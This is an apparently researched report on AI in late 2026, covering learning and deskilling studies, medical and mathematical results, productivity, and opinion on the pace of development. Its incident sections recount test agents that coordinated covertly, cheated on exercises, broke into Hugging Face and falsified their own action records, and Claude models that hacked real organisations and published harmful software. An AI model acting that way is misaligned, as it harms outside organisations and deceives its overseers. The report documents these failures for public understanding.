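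Pupils using the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the no-AI group in practice but 17 percent lower in the exam. Those using the tutor scored 127 percent higher in practice and about the same in the exam. The tutor therefore prevented the harm, but pupils learned no more than they would have without AI.

The 17 percent fall was only about 5 marks out of 100, because the average mark was low. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, convert it to 0.19 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely marks vary. A fall of this size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to a position where about 57 percent of the others score higher, which is still a substantial loss after only four sessions.

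Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned. When practice scores are good, pupils and teachers may not notice the problem until the exam.

### Trials in which AI helped people learn

Contractor and Reyes also ran their own trial, in which AI improved learning. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use ChatGPT. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. On a surprise test a week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead.

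Both gains are uncertain. More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the immediate gain roughly in half. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, but a difference at least as large as the one measured then would occur about 7 times in 100 if AI had no effect.

Other trials support the finding that AI can help. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 of them, including the Turkish one, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests without AI, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. Two of the larger trials lasted longer than a single session:

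- In Sierra Leone, 48 maths classes either used a guided-learning version of Google's Gemini in half their lessons for eight weeks or continued as usual. The classes with AI gained 0.26 standard deviations.
- In Nigeria, secondary school pupils practised English with an AI chatbot in after-school classes that teachers guided. They gained 0.24 standard deviations in English and also did better in their regular school exam.

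This average doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues or Shen and Tamkin, because it covers only students, not working professionals or online volunteers. It also combines results for plain chatbots and specially designed tutors, so a school can't use it to predict what will happen if pupils simply use ChatGPT.

Help that an AI has written in advance can work well too. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a maths trial with 274 people. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for those without help.

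Some trials find no clear effect on skill. Contractor and Reyes report that ChatGPT and a specially designed tutor both helped beginners at a university in Munich with a programming exercise, but students who used either one knew no more or less afterwards than students without AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help improved people's results in a board game while they had it, but made no reliable difference once they no longer had it.

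Experience may also affect whether people gain skill from using AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial of an AI drafting assistant for patent lawyers, in which senior lawyers later did better unaided work but junior ones did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see why the AI's draft was better than their own. If so, beginners may be less able than experienced people to learn from watching AI work.

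### Why help can reduce learning

The main explanation is cognitive offloading. Handing a mental task to a tool saves effort, but that effort is often what produces the learning. Contractor and Reyes use a simple model of a student writing an essay to show how the same AI can increase or reduce learning. If *r* is the effort spent on reading and *w* the effort spent on writing, then

knowledge = *θ*ᵣ*r* + *θ*w*w*

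essay quality = *w* + *φ* × knowledge.

The two values of *θ* measure how much the student learns from each kind of effort, and *φ* measures how much knowledge improves the essay. The student may value knowledge, a good mark or both, and keeps working until the burden of more effort would outweigh its benefit. That burden rises with the square of the effort.

An AI tutor increases *θ*ᵣ, so the student learns more from the same reading and has more reason to read. If an AI writes the essay, the mark no longer depends on the student's work. The next table uses invented values to show how much the student learns if the tutor increases *θ*ᵣ from 1 to 1.5 and the other constants are 1.

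| What the student values | No AI | AI tutors | AI tutors and writes the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and marks equally | 5 | 7.5 | 3.25 |
| Marks only | 3 | 4.25 | 0 |

Students who care only about marks have to learn something to get them when they don't have AI, but they have no reason to learn anything once AI can write their essays. In the trial, students who had AI do all the work handed in much better essays than the no-AI group, but this advantage was gone a week later when they wrote without AI. Only about six students used AI this way.

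Lack of practice doesn't obviously explain why people give up. Liu and colleagues suggest that when AI answers in seconds, people start to expect tasks to be that quick, so working alone feels harder. This makes them more likely to use AI next time, which strengthens the expectation. People who never struggle with a problem also don't discover what they can do, and may give up on tasks they could have finished.

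These explanations are plausible, but the trials didn't test them directly. People may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI, or because skipping didn't reduce their pay. In the second trial, the no-AI group also lost a sidebar, but it contained only three solutions they had already seen. Paying people for correct answers, or testing them the next day, would help distinguish a lasting change in persistence from brief irritation.

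### From minutes of use to years

A 15-minute trial can't show whether its effects fade or build up. If using AI lowers a person's score by 6 points but the effect disappears overnight, the loss is still 6 points after five years of daily use. If AI use instead removes 1 percent of the remaining skill each month, the person loses about 45 percent in five years, although a test after the first month might not detect any change. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they can't tell which pattern is closer to the truth.

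Short trials also tend to fix how long people work. In ordinary life, people often use AI to finish sooner, which can reduce how much they learn even if AI helps them learn faster. In Contractor and Reyes' trial, students spent the same time learning with or without AI. Students without AI improved by about 26 percentage points during the session, and AI added 7.2 points, a 28 percent increase. If students with AI studied for 30 percent less time, and learning were proportional to time, they would learn about 90 percent as much as students without it (1.28 × 0.7).

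*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary school pupils for 30 months. Among pupils who took up AI, homework time fell by about 30 percent, from 64 to 45 minutes, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*. Their homework scores rose by 18 percent, but their scores in monthly exams without AI fell by 20 percent within six months. Scores fell by 18 percent in the high school entrance exam and 24 percent in the college entrance exam, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

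This is the best evidence so far about long-term use, but it doesn't come from a randomised trial. Strömberg and colleagues compared the change in pupils' results after they started using AI with the change in other pupils' results over the same months. A pupil who is losing interest in school might start using AI and also do worse in exams, even if AI has no effect on learning. The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80 percent of AI users who finished homework unusually quickly and scored well on it, while those who kept working as long as before lost little. We would expect this pattern if copying caused the losses, but pupils who had stopped caring about school would probably rush their homework too.

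*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also links AI to less study time and less knowledge, using millions of interactions on a maths learning platform, but it isn't a randomised trial either. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines results from many university studies, found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of AI use. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss that takes two years to appear.

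Trials show what AI caused, but most are small and short. Large datasets cover more people and longer periods, but usually don't record what people can do without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI improves or harms skill across whole populations. The evidence on deskilling is weaker still. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that the trials by Bastani, Liu, and Shen and Tamkin don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill. To do that, researchers would have to test experienced workers repeatedly over several years, with and without AI, and find enough employers willing to assign access to AI at random.

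### The same model, with different instructions

The Turkish trial is the clearest evidence that AI's effect on skill depends on how people use it. Both groups of pupils with AI used the same underlying model, but only those who could get direct answers did worse in the exam. Contractor and Reyes found six trials, including this one, that randomly assigned people to different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, people whom the researchers steered towards doing more of the thinking learned more. Random assignment makes these trials better evidence than comparisons between people who chose to ask for hints and people who chose to ask for answers.

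Steering doesn't always work. In one of the other two trials, written advice on how to learn with ChatGPT made students less likely to paste in questions, but it didn't improve their exam results. A tutor that withholds answers also depends on pupils having no easy way round it, and pupils at home, without a teacher to supervise them, can open an ordinary chatbot in another window.

People are more likely to use AI as a tutor if they have a reason to learn. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, which paid people the same whatever they answered, 61 percent of those with AI said they used it mainly to get answers. Contractor and Reyes gave students lottery tickets for correct answers on tests without AI, and only 9 percent of the AI users had it do all the work. The studies also had different tasks and participants, so the incentive may not explain the whole difference. But schools and employers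 could change incentives without waiting for a better tool, by rewarding what people can do after the AI is switched off.

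## What AI in use has delivered and damaged

By December 2026, ChatGPT had been open to the public for four years, long enough to compare some hopes and fears about AI with what happened. But nobody can observe a world in which companies developed AI more slowly, so it is hard to tell how much of what happened was due to speed. The benefit of faster development is only the time it saves. If a cure arrives in 2030 instead of 2034, speed is responsible for four years of its benefits.

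### Theorems, drugs and diagnoses

In mathematics, the past rate of progress is a rough substitute for that missing comparison. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by the user djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. During a wave of AI results, 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months. The previous record was four in a full year, and at that pace 32 would have taken eight years.

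OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in October, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

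AI has therefore brought a good deal of mathematics forward, probably by years. But slower AI development would only have delayed these proofs, and few people are worse off when a conjecture stays open a little longer.

Delay matters more in medicine, where AI's results are at an earlier stage. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had given the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Phase 3 is the large final test before approval, and the company describes this trial as the first of its kind for a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well, and until then only people in trials can benefit.

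Rentosertib is also poor evidence for speeding up AI now. A drug that has reached Phase 3 must have passed earlier trials, so its designers used AI much weaker than today's. More capable AI might find more drugs like it, but it would do little to shorten a trial that has already begun.

AI could help patients sooner by improving diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in October, that compared an AI system with generalist doctors. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

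| Simulated cases | AI correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from a medical journal | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

These are large differences, but no patient received a diagnosis from either side. Real patients forget symptoms, mention the important one last or refuse a test. Even a correct diagnosis saves a life only if a treatment exists and the doctor would otherwise have missed the disease until it was too late. The study is a good reason to run trials in hospitals, which could measure deaths directly.

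AI that flags growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, is already in routine use. Trials consistently show that it helps doctors find more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. But *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of the evidence, notes that nobody knows whether this reduces deaths, because long-term follow-up is lacking. Many of the extra growths are tiny. Doctors using AI also remove 39 percent more growths of a usually harmless type, which can lead to needless procedures and worry.

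None of these medical results yet includes a measured fall in deaths. AI may well have saved lives already, but we can't tell from this evidence how many. The colonoscopy tool is a narrow system that looks for one thing in one kind of image, so hospitals could have it without anyone building AGI. Someone who wants to slow the development of the most capable general models could still support spreading tools like this faster.

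### Productivity

If AI were already making workers much more productive, national statistics should eventually show it. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years.

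The American economy as a whole grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3 percent. Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes part of an upward revision in that figure to business investment in AI. Building a data centre adds to national output even if nobody ever uses it. Such growth is evidence that investors expect AI to be valuable, but only weak evidence that AI has made workers more productive. The 4.3 percent rate is also well below the 10 percent a year that Jones assumes in his model.

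A national average can hide large gains in a few industries, and companies may need years to reorganise their work around a new technology. AI companies are an obvious place to look for an early effect. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report, because publishing it might help competitors. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, so even people who saw all of it remained very uncertain about the size of the speedup.

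### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. OpenAI let researchers from two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the break-in. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

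OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises and meant each to work alone. Some exercises were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own exercise to get information for the others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the exercises were graded.

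Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in because they thought it would help the group. Some also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found such falsification in about 7 percent of the records it examined, though every case was small. The attack was pointless even as cheating, because many agents already had the answers they needed. They kept going because they believed OpenAI would check how they had got those answers, but OpenAI had no such check.

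According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems, but didn't affect its customers' data. Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he fears that a more capable group of agents that was equally misaligned could cause a catastrophe, and that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

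The incident supports part of that fear, because it showed that agents can organise themselves on a large scale without instructions and may take actions they recognise as unauthorised. But these agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The incident also can't confirm Amodei's timetable, which is a forecast about AI capability.

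OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing. One of its teams had seen agents leaving messages in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise what this meant. The main attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced a break-in on the 16th. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on the 19th, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day, nine days after it began.

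OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators spent six days at the company and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI to read it, although they describe that AI as often unreliable. They also say that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and the public would know much less without OpenAI's cooperation.

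### Incidents that took months to find

After the break-in, Anthropic searched its own records. It reported that by 30 July it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

The search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR, then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given that model internet access.

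Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. When researchers replayed parts of that incident and added clues that the targets were real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

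Only three incidents occurred in 141,006 runs, mainly because the situation that led to them was rare, so the low rate is a poor guide to how the models behave when they have the opportunity. In a later simulation of a similar situation, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time. Anthropic's checks before release had not warned of misbehaviour this serious, partly because they had never included such a situation.

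The January incident also shows how a clean record can mislead. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR said its confidence rested partly on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident. But an early version of the model had broken into outside systems in January, and nobody had noticed by the time of the review. The discovery doesn't refute METR's remark, which was about public use, but it means METR and Anthropic both assessed the risk without knowing about a relevant failure.

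According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Until they do, nobody can use the number of reported incidents to rank companies or tell whether AI is getting safer. A company that searches 481 million records will probably find more failures than one that searches none, even if its models fail less often.

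It is also unclear how much haste contributed. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet, and careful people make that kind of mistake too. A slower pace would have given both companies more time to check their tests and follow up on early signs, but they would still have had to use that time well.

### Doctors who worked without AI after using it

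Budzyń and colleagues' colonoscopy study of deskilling covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had started using AI to flag adenomas. The doctors used AI for some examinations but not others, so the researchers could compare their unaided results before and after the centres introduced it.

| Period | Examinations without AI | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
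| Three months after | 648 | 22.4% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. It found no other study that directly showed doctors losing skill after using AI.

Since nobody assigned AI at random, something else may have caused the fall. The time of year or a longer trend could have contributed. If staff tended to use AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the remaining patients would have dropped even if the doctors were as good as ever. Detection was still lower after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could only adjust for what they had recorded. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also gave several reasons not to blame AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

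Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have forgotten anything. Each had already performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, and three months is a short time to lose a skill practised so often. The researchers suggest that regular use of AI can leave doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. An adenoma missed through inattention is just as bad for the patient, but attention is probably easier to recover than a lost skill.

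A Norwegian trial is consistent with that possibility. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases and measured how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
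| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and the trial found no clear loss or gain in skill afterwards. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

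That is encouraging, but six experienced doctors are too few to rule out a lasting loss. The trial's margin of error for them includes a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. AI made no clear difference to their results while they used it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

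A drop in doctors' unaided detection rate matters to a hospital only when they work without AI. Suppose that AI raises adenoma detection from 28.4 to 33.4 percent (an invented figure) when doctors use it, but lowers their unaided rate to 22.4 percent. The hospital would then have to use AI in about 55 percent of examinations to find adenomas in as many patients as before. If it used AI in every examination, it would find them in more patients than before, until the system failed.

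People can lose skills over a longer period. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. No comparable group has used today's AI for that long.

### Handing over judgement in conversation

People can also give up judgement in their private lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone:

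- The AI could distort the person's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion that they were being followed.
- The person could let the AI make moral judgements for them, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- The person could let the AI make choices that ought to reflect their own values, for example by sending romantic messages that it had written word for word.

The researchers called a conversation "potential" if it could have one of these effects. They separately counted conversations with signs that the effect had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or returning to say that a message the AI had written "wasn't me".

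| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort reality | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs of a distorted view of reality | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs of actions that went against the person's values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

These rates are low, but for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 percent would be 76,000. The problem was more common in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

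The true rates could be higher or lower. Sharma and colleagues regard their counts of actual harm as a likely lower bound because someone who regrets taking the AI's advice may never return to say so. But an AI model classified the cases. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose test on a four-level scale, since rating a moderate case as severe would still pass.

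The study also has no comparison group. People took bad advice from friends, horoscopes and websites before chatbots existed, and some of those who asked Claude might otherwise have turned to a worse source. To find out whether AI leaves people with less control over their lives, researchers would need to know what similar people did without it.

Users gave a thumbs-up to the potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. This is worrying because developers train models partly on what people like, so a company that followed these ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases also became more common among the conversations that users rated. The researchers don't know why, though the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed.

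This is a different kind of disempowerment from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. A society could lose control of its economy while everyone in it had sensible conversations with chatbots. Sharma and colleagues also don't count every lost skill as a loss of power. They exclude, for example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. A rate of one in 1,300 therefore doesn't measure how close humanity is to losing collective control, or how much skill people have lost.

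### Four years without a catastrophe

No AI has caused mass death or a permanent loss of human control since ChatGPT appeared, but this is only weak evidence of safety. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 10 percent a year, four years would still pass without one about 66 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent if the chance were 1 percent a year. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of only 59 percent. We would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance was below 1 percent.

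Even 300 years would be enough only if AI stayed the same, and most of the four-year record concerns models much weaker than the latest ones. Weeks of safe public use are reasonable evidence about the model used, but weaker evidence about its successor. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

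More capable models don't have to behave worse. In Anthropic's simulation, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they could behave better or worse in a real system. But a model that misbehaves less often can still do more damage if each failure is more serious. At those rates, the expected damage would be higher with a newer model if each of its failures did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as one by Mythos 5.

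## What the public, experts and AI companies say about the pace

Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so decisions about how fast to build stronger AI depend partly on opinion. In the autumn of 2026, most Americans polled said AI was developing too fast, and the heads of several leading AI companies said it should slow down. They may have had different reasons, since people can want slower AI because they fear losing their jobs or because they fear extinction.

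### What Americans tell pollsters

The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September. Sixty-four percent said AI in the United States was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said it was developing too fast. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, so the overall majority is very unlikely to be due to chance.

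In the same poll, about 8 in 10 people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. A Minnesota truck driver told the reporters that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the motorway all day and night, an objection that would remain even if AI were proven never to kill anyone.

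In October 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 percent answered "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Someone can like today's chatbots and still fear their successors. One person might call a 10 percent chance "somewhat likely" and another might use the same words for 60 percent, so the poll is better evidence of widespread worry than of any particular estimate.

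Häggström argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of most of the world's people. These polls are good evidence that companies lack the American public's approval for their present pace. Using a chatbot doesn't amount to public approval, because a customer can't accept a risk on behalf of everyone else.

The polls don't show which tradeoffs people would accept. AP-NORC asked about speed without mentioning any, and some people who want slower AI might change their minds if it meant waiting five more years for a cancer drug. Others might want to stop altogether if they learned how dangerous some researchers think AI is. Americans are also only about 4 percent of the people who would share the risk. A worldwide poll that described the likely gains, losses and uncertainties before asking people to choose would be better evidence of consent.

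Elected governments could decide the pace of AI development for their citizens, but in the AP-NORC poll only 31 percent approved of how President Trump was handling AI, and 39 percent trusted neither party to handle it well.

### Why researchers' estimates differ so much

More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This majority, like the public's, may include people who want quite different policies. Amodei, for example, would count as favouring a slowdown, but he opposes a pause.

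*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an earlier survey that separated such views better. It let people choose between never building AGI, building it eventually but not soon, building it soon but not as fast as possible, and developing more powerful systems as fast as possible.

Estimates of the danger vary even more than views about speed. The table gives some of the best-known figures.

| Who gave the estimate | What they were estimating | Probability |
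|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction within 100 years | Mean 14.4% |
| Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, 2023 | That AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation | 10–25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Mean 50.5% |

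The figures in the first and last rows come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and the figures for Bengio and Amodei come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Of the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey, 1,321 answered the question in the first row.

The gap between the median and the mean in that row shows how much researchers disagree. Five people who answered 1, 2, 5, 10 and 63 percent would produce the same median (5 percent) and mean (16.2 percent) as the survey. People can quote whichever figure makes the danger look smaller or larger, but neither describes a view that most researchers share.

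The estimates differ partly because the questions differ. Bengio's "catastrophic" could include disasters that leave most people alive and free, while the researchers' question covered only permanent ones. The period matters too. If the danger were constant, a 14.4 percent chance over 100 years would be only about 1.5 percent per decade. SmarterArticles reports that a senior safety researcher at one of the largest AI companies recently put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent, which is more than six times that ten-year figure.

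People may also make different assumptions about how others will respond. The Harvard question specified that AI development would continue "unimpeded", which may have led people to give higher estimates. Someone who expects governments to step in could give a lower number than someone who doesn't, even if both agree on how dangerous AI would be without intervention. Some estimates also apply only if AI outperforms people at every task. A person who thinks this has a 50 percent chance of happening, and that it would then bring a 20 percent chance of disaster, could report either 20 percent or 10 percent.

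People who spend an evening hearing about extinction from AI are probably more worried about it than most, so the Harvard audience's 50.5 percent is not evidence that AI researchers underestimate the danger. The researchers' lower figure may still be wrong, because they answered in 2023, before most of the progress and incidents that changed Amodei's mind.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts of AI progress with what happened over the next 18 months. The public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to take company leaders seriously when they say powerful AI is near. It is a much weaker reason to trust their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which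 nobody can score in the same way, because even if no catastrophe happens, we won't know whether the chance was 1 percent or 25 percent.

### The July letter from AI company employees

Some of the people best placed to see AI progress have asked for a way to slow it down. The July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, argues as follows:

1. Companies may be close to automating AI research.
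2. This could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it.
3. Society may therefore need the option of buying time.
4. Competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the means to slow everyone together.

Therefore, the US government should support an international effort to develop the means.

Much like Carlsmith's proposal, the statement asks for the ability to slow AI development, not for a slowdown itself. That probably made it easier to sign. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, some of whom may think the present pace is fine. Others went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the situation "a deadly race" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing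 ways to do so voluntarily, before the government got involved.

The letter is strong evidence that some senior people inside the companies are concerned about speed. But employees chose whether to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't measure what share of their colleagues agreed with them.

### Amodei's change of mind

In September, Amodei went further than the letter and argued that companies should slow the growth of AI capability. Amodei writes that slowing down in 2023 to study that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of serious deception or cyberattacks.

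He changed his mind for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, he took the break-in at Hugging Face as a warning about the whole industry.

His argument about 2023 is reasonable if the purpose of a slowdown is to experiment on models. But he also wants extra time now for the public to decide how society should use AI, and that debate didn't need stronger models. Governments could have spent 2023 working out how to inspect data centres or verify a treaty. They might well have wasted the time, since the danger then seemed remote to most politicians, but if they had used it well, there would be less need to rush this work now.

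Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and check that everyone complies.

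He described several levels of ambition for the third step, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on, while testing every model before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

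The comparison with arms control works only in part. Each side could count the other's missile silos from space, but satellites can't see what a data centre is computing. Cutting missiles also reduced the potential destruction immediately, whereas slowing AI helps only if people use the extra time well.

### Support from rivals, and what they committed to

Three of Amodei's main competitors backed him within hours, but they didn't all promise the same thing. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records their responses. Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown from across the industry, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and, ABC News reports, said OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators.

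Of the three responses, only Altman's included a specific commitment. He also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for new laws or an exemption from antitrust rules before working on safety. Antitrust law may be an obstacle to Amodei's second step, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. The law wouldn't stop a company from slowing down by itself.

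David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, made the same point less kindly. According to Berkowitz, he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape the rules in their own favour. The challenge is a fair test of the companies' sincerity, but it doesn't show whether the policy is good. A factory owner can sincerely want a law against dumping waste in the river and still be unwilling to be the only one paying for clean disposal while competitors undercut her.

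### Objections from Washington and Beijing

Trump opposed a slowdown because he wanted to keep America's lead over China. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he told reporters, according to TechRadar. China's government also objected. Its foreign ministry called the companies' warnings "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook and said that confrontation would disrupt international efforts to govern AI.

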